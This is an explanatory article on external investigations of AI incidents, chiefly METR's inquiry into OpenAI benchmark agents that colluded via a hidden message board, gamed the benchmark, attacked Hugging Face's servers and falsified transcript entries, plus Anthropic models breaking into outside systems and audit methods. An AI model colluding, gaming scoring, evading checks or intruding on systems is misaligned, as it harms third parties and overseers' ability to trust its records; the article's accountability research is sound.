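In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. Each exercise requires the agent to retrieve a secret code by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. OpenAI meant its tens of thousands of agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in an internal software store. Many had exercises that nobody could solve as instructed because of a flaw in the benchmark. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents developed a general method of cheating within four hours. They wrongly expected their transcripts to be checked, and then spent days looking for a way around the check. Some hoped to find out how the scoring worked from data stored at Hugging Face. On 11 July, about 700 agents joined an attack on its servers and reached private data. Hugging Face locked out the remaining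 agents on 13 July.

### What the investigators could ask

On 29 July, the day after METR published its framework for investigating such incidents, it agreed a scope with OpenAI. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. The agreement listed seven questions, all about the attack and the agents' behaviour. Six closely resemble questions in METR's framework. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. Wijk and colleagues list these topics as out of scope:

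- whether the attack was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how much damage the agents did to the security of the systems they entered
- whether agents used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face
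- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

The first three topics come from METR's framework. They are important for predicting the next incident, because a company that doesn't know how a behaviour arose can't be confident that its next model won't behave the same way.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. It chose 26 June as the start because, by its account, a model first gained administrator access to the software store that day. It chose 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. In practice, almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The dates excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the days after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The period makes sense for a study of the attack itself, but it is too short to show how the agents came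 to behave like this or how far they got.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators could not run it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. An outsider would most want the model to test whether it would do something worse in other circumstances, but the agreement excluded that question, so access alone would not have been enough.

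The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They could ask for more data and question staff, and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from their report, except a general description of the scope and terms.

### How two days became six

On the first visit, which ended on 31 July, OpenAI at first provided about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. When the investigators asked for more, it provided about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries on the board. Most entries were fragments of files, so together they made up just over 70,000 messages and files. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions from what they had seen.

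OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen this way help investigators reconstruct a break-in, but they can't show what share of the agents took part, because they are less likely to include agents that stayed out. On 3 August, the investigators proposed a much broader set of data. OpenAI kept the existing set because collecting the rest would take considerably longer, and invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August.

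To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board during this second visit and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and gathered about 1,200 transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300 with the earlier selection. It invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August.

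When the investigators repeated the check, they found the exact origin of 93 messages out of 100 and a probable author for six more. With a sample this small, the true share of messages without an author could still be as high as about 5%. But the investigators now had most of the evidence, up from less than a third. They learned only on this third visit that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

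### AI agents as readers

Three people working for six days provide at most 18 person-days, so each person-day would have had to cover about 72 transcripts and 3,900 messages or files. The real workload was heavier because the set of about 1,200 transcripts was available only for the last two days, or about 200 transcripts per person-day.

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. One million tokens of ordinary English is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of one million tokens each would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

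The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to warn a human, the model searched every transcript for relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, and wrote up the results. The investigators checked what they could. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and gave them the computing for free. They used about $400,000 worth, or about $300 per transcript.

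The AI agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the 12 searches, so their reading time remained a limit even though AI did most of the work.

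GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second AI review the case, and it wrote that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

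GPT-5.6 Sol was analysing an incident in which it had taken part, making up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Bias in favour of other agents would be worse than random error because it would make every summary milder, while random mistakes tend to cancel out over a thousand transcripts. A model from a different developer could have reread a sample as a check, but that would have meant either sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor or running a downloadable model on OpenAI's own computers.

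Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI. For some findings, the loss of reliability is small because a person can read the passage the AI found. The loss is larger when the AI reports finding nothing. The search for agents that tried to warn a human returned ten passages. Between three and six showed an agent considering a warning, and none showed an agent sending one. To be sure no agent sent one, a person would have to read everything the AI did not return.

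### Falsified records

In at least 96 transcripts, just over 7% of the total, agents deliberately falsified entries, so the transcript shows a different command or result from what happened on the computer. For example, one command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows it immediately returning "SPOOFTEST". The agents were experimenting with ways to deceive the scoring program, and every case the investigators found was a small, easily recognised test.

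A more ambitious falsification would be harder to see. The search that produced the 96 cases also missed some that the investigators knew of, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. Wijk and colleagues argued that a large gap separates these tests from a forgery that erases all evidence of itself, so they would expect to find attempts of intermediate quality, and they found none. That is reasonable, but it holds only if the AI searching the transcripts would have recognised an intermediate case.

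The investigators could still use the transcripts because they had other evidence to compare them with. The agents had falsified commands and results but showed no interest in altering the record of their own reasoning, and their preparations for each falsification remained visible. The message board was a separate record, so an investigator could spot the contradiction if an agent announced there that it had entered a server while its transcript showed it doing something harmless. Hugging Face had also published a timeline of the attack, based on what happened on its side.

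The restricted date range made the problem worse. OpenAI reported that by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran the message board. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, so agents could have altered messages about the attack before they were saved. The investigators thought this unlikely, but they could not check, because the period after 13 July was out of scope and they had no transcripts from it. An investigator limited to one week may still need records from the following week to find out whether someone tampered with the evidence.

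### What the investigators found out

Wijk and colleagues call their answers to the seven questions preliminary. In brief, they are:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them? | About 95% of the agents were copies of the internal model, which OpenAI said it did not intend for production; the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public |
| What instructions did the agents have? | To solve an ExploitGym exercise using only the specified weakness |
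| What did they do, and in what order? | A timeline from the first messages to the lock-out on 13 July |
| How did they reason? | They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but wanted to learn about the scoring and help other agents |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files |
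| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, since roughly 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken in the specified way, which drove agents to look for cheats |

The answer on collaboration has the best support, because the transcripts and the message board confirm each other. The answer on motives depends mainly on passages of reasoning that AI agents selected. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is the least certain, because the searches could have missed clear cases of deception, and a few of those would change the finding.

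OpenAI's first public account, reported by The Decoder in July, was that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. The investigators went further, concluding that most of the agents were trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

The scope kept investigators from pursuing some leads. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents so readily followed each other's requests. In an open-ended investigation, the next step would have been to examine that training, but it was out of scope here.

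The investigators also don't know why the attack lost momentum. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that GPT-5.6 Sol had identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators suspect some outside process ended them. The report doesn't establish whether this was a safeguard or an accident, which makes a large difference to how safe OpenAI's systems were.

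### The dispute over independence

Goyal and colleagues describe the work as the only external investigation of the incident, and stress how few people, days and questions it involved. Other critics argued that it was not independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed to only seven questions and supplied the evidence. It could also cut the text and decide whether to invite the same people after the next incident. The critics thought OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny.

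A footnote by the investigators partly supports this. They wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to them beyond what the report notes.

In OpenAI's defence, it invited the investigators back twice, both times after they pointed out gaps in the data. It could have stopped after two days, with a report based on less than a third of the relevant activity. It provided over a thousand unredacted transcripts with raw chains of thought, and allowed the investigators to publish embarrassing findings, such as the falsified records.

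This defence is fairly convincing for the seven questions, but it doesn't apply to the topics that the agreement excluded. The investigators had agreed not to examine whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a broader pattern, and this soon proved important. Within two weeks of the report, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this, according to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*.

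### What an accident investigator can demand

Some critics wanted an investigator with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents. The law gives the NTSB its powers, so it doesn't have to negotiate them with the airline or the manufacturer:

| | NTSB after an air accident | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the investigation | Legal duty | OpenAI's agreement |
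| Questions | The facts, circumstances and probable cause | Seven agreed questions |
| Evidence | Can enter the site, inspect records and take wreckage for testing | Data that OpenAI provided, some of it on request |
| Witnesses | Can order people to testify under oath | Nine researchers who volunteered their time |
| Time | Often a year or more | Six days on site |
| Report | The NTSB decides what to conclude and publish | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

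In the Hugging Face case, the internal model is the closest equivalent to the wreckage of a crash, and an investigator with the NTSB's powers could have demanded that OpenAI preserve it and make it available for tests. OpenAI would not even have had to report the attack under SB 53, California's law on the most capable models. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers only a narrow class of critical incidents.

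The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates. It asks manufacturers and airlines to lend it engineers, because they know the aircraft best, but it doesn't let them write the conclusions. It can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. US law prevents people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's reports as evidence, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information. An AI investigator with the same powers would still need OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company assembled a dataset.

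Aviation also has better records. Airliners must carry flight recorders that can survive a crash, and a pilot can't rewrite the data. OpenAI's agents could falsify entries in their own transcripts, and a legal power to demand those transcripts would not have made them more accurate.

### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

On 9 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had signed a broader agreement with METR. In four incidents, Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions plans for an independent review by METR.

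The agreement lets METR examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents to look for a broader pattern. Anthropic also permits its employees to share confidential information with METR. The inquiry was initially set to last eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Eight weeks is 40 working days, compared with six days on site at OpenAI.

The inquiry led Anthropic to a fourth incident before METR had published anything. Anthropic had originally searched about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. That incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481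 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is much better evidence than the first search provided. But Anthropic had Claude judge the behaviour of Claude models, so the same sympathy that GPT-5.6 Sol showed could have biased the result. METR could test for this by rereading a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared.

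If METR began work on the day of the announcement, the first eight weeks ended on 4 November. It appears to have published no findings by late November. Its 5 November report on the pace of Anthropic's development is separate work (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). On 20 October, METR also published a short review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, on much narrower terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

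## How much confidence limited access can support

Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's own text to work from, so they could judge whether the company's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether that evidence was accurate. Their review therefore gives readers some assurance, or justified confidence, about Anthropic's reasoning, but very little about its evidence.

An evaluator can write "we found no problem" after a day reading a company's summary, a week testing a model, or four months searching the company's transcripts. The statement is informative only if the evaluator would probably have found a problem if there had been one.

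Accountants give two standard levels of assurance. A review gives limited assurance. The accountant mainly asks questions and looks for figures that don't fit, then reports finding nothing to suggest the accounts were wrong. A full audit gives reasonable assurance, because the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the accounts are right in all important respects.

### Four levels of assurance

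*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a similar scale for AI developers, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably do some of the auditing.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | API access to several versions, raw chain of thought, filters that can be switched off, a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
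| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system, process or decision | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
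| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has compromised the hardware supply chain or invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might spend three weeks testing a model through an API and find no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would not learn whether the developer has a second, undisclosed model or whether staff ignore a written policy. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call such a short engagement an audit.

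At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, confirms that the model it is examining is the one customers use, and compares written procedures with what staff do. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not a long-running effort to conceal something.

An AAL-3 auditor can also look for undisclosed training runs by tracking what the company's computing power was used for, a method called compute accounting. If the declared runs account for only 80% of the work the company's chips did, the company has to explain the other 20%.

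AAL-4 is for a company that may be trying hard to deceive its auditors. The developer would need logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and hardware that can prove which programs it ran. Several independently chosen teams would inspect buildings and interview staff at short notice, take some chips apart destructively to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal undeclared computing power. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from the verification of arms control treaties and think it might one day be used for an agreement between the United States and China. They consider it infeasible today, and suggest late 2027 as a possible date if serious investment starts soon.

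They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. One reason to go beyond AAL-1 is to avoid what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a developer may protect its public API well but store the weights on a poorly guarded server. An audit of only the API would then badly underestimate the risk of the weights being stolen.

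The scale is useful for comparing audits, but real examinations don't always fit it. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly the access of AAL-1, and several pre-release tests in 2025 and 2026 were too short even for that level. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack read far more internal material than AAL-1 includes, but they had only six days and could not run the main model. Assigning their work a single level would hide either how much they read or what they couldn't do. They also used about $400,000 of computing, so the cost estimates, which Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain, may be low for investigations of that size.

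### What a clean sample can show

An evaluator who samples records at random can calculate how much a clean result proves. Suppose a share *p* of a developer's transcripts contains some kind of misbehaviour, and the evaluator draws *n* of them. Each is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

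If all *n* transcripts turn out clean, the evaluator can work out how common the misbehaviour could still be. The usual convention is to find the rate at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 clean transcripts, the upper bound is 1%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of samples that size would contain at least one bad transcript. But a developer with a million transcripts and a rate just under 1% would still have almost 10,000 bad transcripts.

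| Records drawn at random | Upper bound on the rate if all are clean | Chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,300 | 0.23% | 12% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. A random sample of that size from all of a developer's records would have only a 12% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. An agent may do millions of runs, so a behaviour this rare could still occur hundreds of times.

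These figures assume that the reader recognises every case. If an AI model reads the transcripts and detects only half of the cases, 300 clean transcripts provide only as much evidence as 150 would with a perfect reader, and the upper bound doubles to 2%. The figures also assume that the evaluator draws each transcript individually. If the evaluator picks three training runs and reads 100 transcripts from each, the sample may provide little more evidence than three individually drawn transcripts, because a faulty grader tends to affect all of one run and none of the others.

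Neither formula works for records that the developer selected. Suppose 5,000 of a company's 100,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour. The chance that 300 random transcripts are all clean is about one in five million. But if the company picks 300 from a team whose agents never misbehave in this way, all 300 will be clean. The evaluator can't tell from the clean transcripts how they were chosen. The 3/*n* bound on the misbehaviour rate would be 1%, although the true rate is 5%.

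This can happen without the company intending it. A bound calculated from the 141,000 transcripts of Anthropic's first search would not have applied to the overlooked set that contained the fourth incident.

An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by asking the company for a fixed, numbered list of every transcript and then picking numbers at random itself. The bound then applies only to transcripts on the list, so the evaluator still has to check that the list is complete. In the Hugging Face investigation, tracing random messages back to their transcripts was one such check. For test results, even perfect random sampling gives a bound only on how the model behaves in tests, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

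### When the auditor cannot see enough

Financial auditors have rules for missing evidence. A scope limitation means an auditor cannot get the evidence that an opinion requires, for example because a fire destroyed the records or the client refuses to hand them over. Under the international standard ISA 705, if the gap could hide an important error in a limited part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" that part. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues a disclaimer and gives no opinion.

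Suppose an auditor cannot get into a warehouse to count the stock. The auditor would probably qualify the opinion if the stock makes up 8% of the company's assets, and disclaim an opinion if it makes up 70%. Under the similar American standard, AS 3105, an auditor should also ordinarily disclaim if the client imposed a significant restriction.

Brundage and colleagues cite both standards when they recommend that AI auditors draw adverse inferences if a company refuses access without adequate justification, but the standards don't go that far. An auditor who couldn't count the stock says so, but doesn't conclude that the stock is missing. An adverse opinion, which states that the accounts are wrong, requires evidence of that. AI developers sometimes have good security reasons to refuse access, so an evaluator who assumed the worst after every refusal would often be mistaken. Brundage and colleagues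 partly address this by proposing arbitration for disputes about access.

No standard requires AI evaluators to qualify a conclusion or decline to give one, though some have done so by choice. Apollo Research came close to a disclaimer when it gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it had too little time. The terms of its current work at OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, provide for reports that list the questions Apollo couldn't assess, which would allow something like a qualified opinion.

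US securities regulators generally do not accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion, so the company has a strong reason to give the auditor the access it needs. But Anthropic could release Opus 4.6 without Apollo's assessment.

Evaluators can at least state their access in a form that readers can compare. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed that evaluations come with a structured summary of who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, the access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others can review the work. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as conflicts of interest or the level of access to the model.

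A shortened card for three of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports might look like this:

| | October 2025 | 20 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | METR, unpaid | METR, unpaid | METR, unpaid |
| Scope | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Section on misalignment | Section on automated research |
| Access | Unredacted report, other internal documents, written answers, interviews | Internal version of the report only | Private version of the report and extensive internal data |
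| Anthropic's control over publication | Review before publication; no changes | Veto; minor changes after comments | Right to redact non-public information |

All three appeared under METR's name as external reviews of an Anthropic report, so without these details a reader could easily give them equal weight.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic produced the report as practice for possible future obligations under its safety framework. The report considers nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning its successor's training data. Its argument depends on three general claims about Opus 4: it was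 unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. Anthropic had to confirm or deny a checklist of METR's assumptions, such as that training had never penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought, and that no version had been seen underperforming on purpose. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers, which would make a false answer riskier.

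METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately, but it had completed only one such interview by the time it published. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. But one interview is very weak evidence. Even if METR had picked the employee at random, the sampling formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the share of staff whose accounts would have conflicted with the answers.

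METR's follow-up questions achieved more. Anthropic had first answered that there was negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have found this problem by checking the report's logic, which was sound if the original answer was true, so it depended on Anthropic to find it. METR also could not directly verify other information, such as Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective compute from earlier models to Opus 4.

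METR sorted its objections by severity. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant issue added real uncertainty to one of its claims, and a critical issue would probably change the conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic's revisions, the final version listed 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical issues.

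A significant issue for METR was that Opus 4 might have learned to conceal misaligned aims without writing anything about them in its chain of thought. METR also thought Anthropic had underestimated how much the model's ability to recognise tests could distort the alignment assessment, and found that Anthropic had not explained how difficult some kinds of sabotage would be, including poisoning training data. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

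#### Agreeing with a conclusion for other reasons

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning the chance that the assessment would detect misalignment if it existed. METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR (2026) drew on Anthropic's documents, its own measurement of the model's time horizon, and preliminary results from unpublished tests.

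METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That track record is reasonable evidence about the model, but nobody had this evidence when Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6. The review therefore supports METR's conclusion more strongly than it supports the decision to release.

METR's review of May 2026 distinguished more sharply between Anthropic's conclusion and its argument. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR judged that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and a flawed framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own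 research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic's reasoning also left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so contribute to the danger, well before automating it completely. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. In the updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

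METR's main finding was that Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but that Anthropic's report did not give good grounds for believing it. A company that reaches the right answer with a weak method may use the same method on its next model and get the wrong answer.

#### Reviewing an argument and building one

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes confirmation, in which an outsider checks the developer's own assessment, from work in which the outsider applies different methods. Confirmation can expose circular arguments, selective use of evidence and tests that don't measure what they claim to. The Forum acknowledges, though, that documents describe how a safeguard should work but give little idea of how it performs under stress.

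A reviewer also starts with the risks the developer has listed and the claims into which it has divided the problem. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the case on misalignment has eight main claims. The third is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It has four supporting claims, two of which are only that this is "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose two safeguards each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. Both will miss it 4% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but 20% of the time if the model's ability to recognise tests defeats both. A reviewer can spot such a dependence in the text, but needs experiments to measure it.

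An evaluator who builds an independent case chooses the question and decides what evidence would answer it. METR did this for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. Building an independent case takes much more time and access, and the evaluator can make mistakes that the developer's specialists would avoid. The developer also gets less feedback on its own reasoning, which it will use again after the evaluator leaves.

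In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set itself. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes that threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe its models had reached it.

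METR could question this because it had done its own study of Anthropic's pace of development, based partly on the test scores of public and internal models. It estimated that the pace had roughly doubled by October, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

Some of METR's evidence had weaknesses like those it had criticised in May. The Indian Express reports that METR used informal Slack polls and interviews in which staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-ratings are hard to calibrate even when METR collects them, though in November METR also had the test scores.

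Even with this much access, METR could not say for certain whether the July models had crossed the threshold. The range of 1.3 to 3 extends above and below two, and it describes October rather than July. Readers of the public version see less than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. According to Rodriguez, METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

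## Trade secrets, security and what developers withhold

Anthropic could show METR the evidence behind the 80% figure but keep it from the public, because their agreement let Anthropic redact non-public information. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of Anthropic's report that included five passages missing from the public version. Developers refuse to share some other information even in confidence.

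### What counts as a trade secret

Under US law, almost any business or technical information, including methods, designs and code, can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021). The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means.

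The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, traces this wording to TRIPS, a World Trade Organization agreement.

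A cheaper way to train a model would normally qualify as a trade secret in both the United States and the European Union. The number of alarms that staff closed without reading probably would not qualify in the United States, because a rival could hardly make money from it. A company might find it easier to claim that number as a trade secret in Europe, because the preamble to the EU directive counts harm to the owner's business or financial interests as a sign of commercial value. But the preamble also says that protection should not extend to disclosures in the public interest that reveal directly relevant misconduct. Even if the number is not a trade secret, a confidentiality agreement can cover it, so an evaluator may still be unable to disclose it.

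A developer can tell an evaluator a trade secret without losing legal protection for it, because neither definition requires that only the owner know the secret. If six evaluators sign a confidentiality agreement before they read about a training method, the method is still not generally known, and the agreement counts as a reasonable measure to protect it. Under US law, an evaluator who knowingly breaks that duty by disclosing the method without consent has misappropriated it. The developer could lose protection by being careless, for example by emailing the method to 300 people who had not agreed to keep it confidential.

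Trade secret law can't make a competitor forget what it has learned, and it doesn't protect a secret from a rival that discovers it independently. A developer therefore has reason to be careful even with evaluators who are legally bound to confidentiality. But trade secrecy is only a reason for evaluators to keep information confidential, and the developer needs a further argument to refuse them access.

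### Four reasons to withhold information

Developers also withhold information to protect their systems, their users and their position in court. A promise of confidentiality helps with some of these concerns much more than with others:

| Reason | Example | Who could be harmed | Does a promise of confidentiality help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | A training method | The company | Yes, if the evaluator keeps the promise |
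| Security of weights and systems | The weights, or a gap in the monitoring | The company and possibly the public | Only partly, since a hacker can steal from an honest evaluator |
| Users' privacy | Conversations with a chatbot | The users | Only partly, since the users never agreed to let the evaluator read them |
| Legal privilege | A memo to the company's lawyers about an incident | The company, if somebody sues it | Usually not |

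In the United States, a company that voluntarily shows an outsider a memo protected by legal privilege usually loses the privilege, even if the outsider promises to keep the memo confidential. People suing the company may then be able to obtain it. A trade secret shared under the same promise can stay protected. But legal privilege covers communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. If an engineer told the company's lawyer that she saw an alarm on 9 July, an evaluator who can't read the lawyer's notes can still ask her what she saw.

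A developer can have several reasons to withhold the same record. The transcript of one training run might contain a user's medical question, a password for an internal server and clues to how the company trains its models. The developer could remove the question and the password and show the rest in confidence. If the developer withholds the whole transcript as "confidential", the evaluator can't propose this, because the evaluator doesn't know which parts are sensitive.

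### The argument for narrow access

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Some of the information inside the company is very valuable.
2. Each outsider who learns it makes a leak more likely.
3. The expected loss from a leak could exceed the benefit of the audit.
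4. Outsiders should therefore get only narrow access.

There is good evidence that some of the information developers withhold is valuable. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) warns that a rival who knows enough about a company's training methods and data could build a similar model without stealing the weights. It cites the case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2025 with stealing information about the computer systems Google uses to train its AI. The report comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project.

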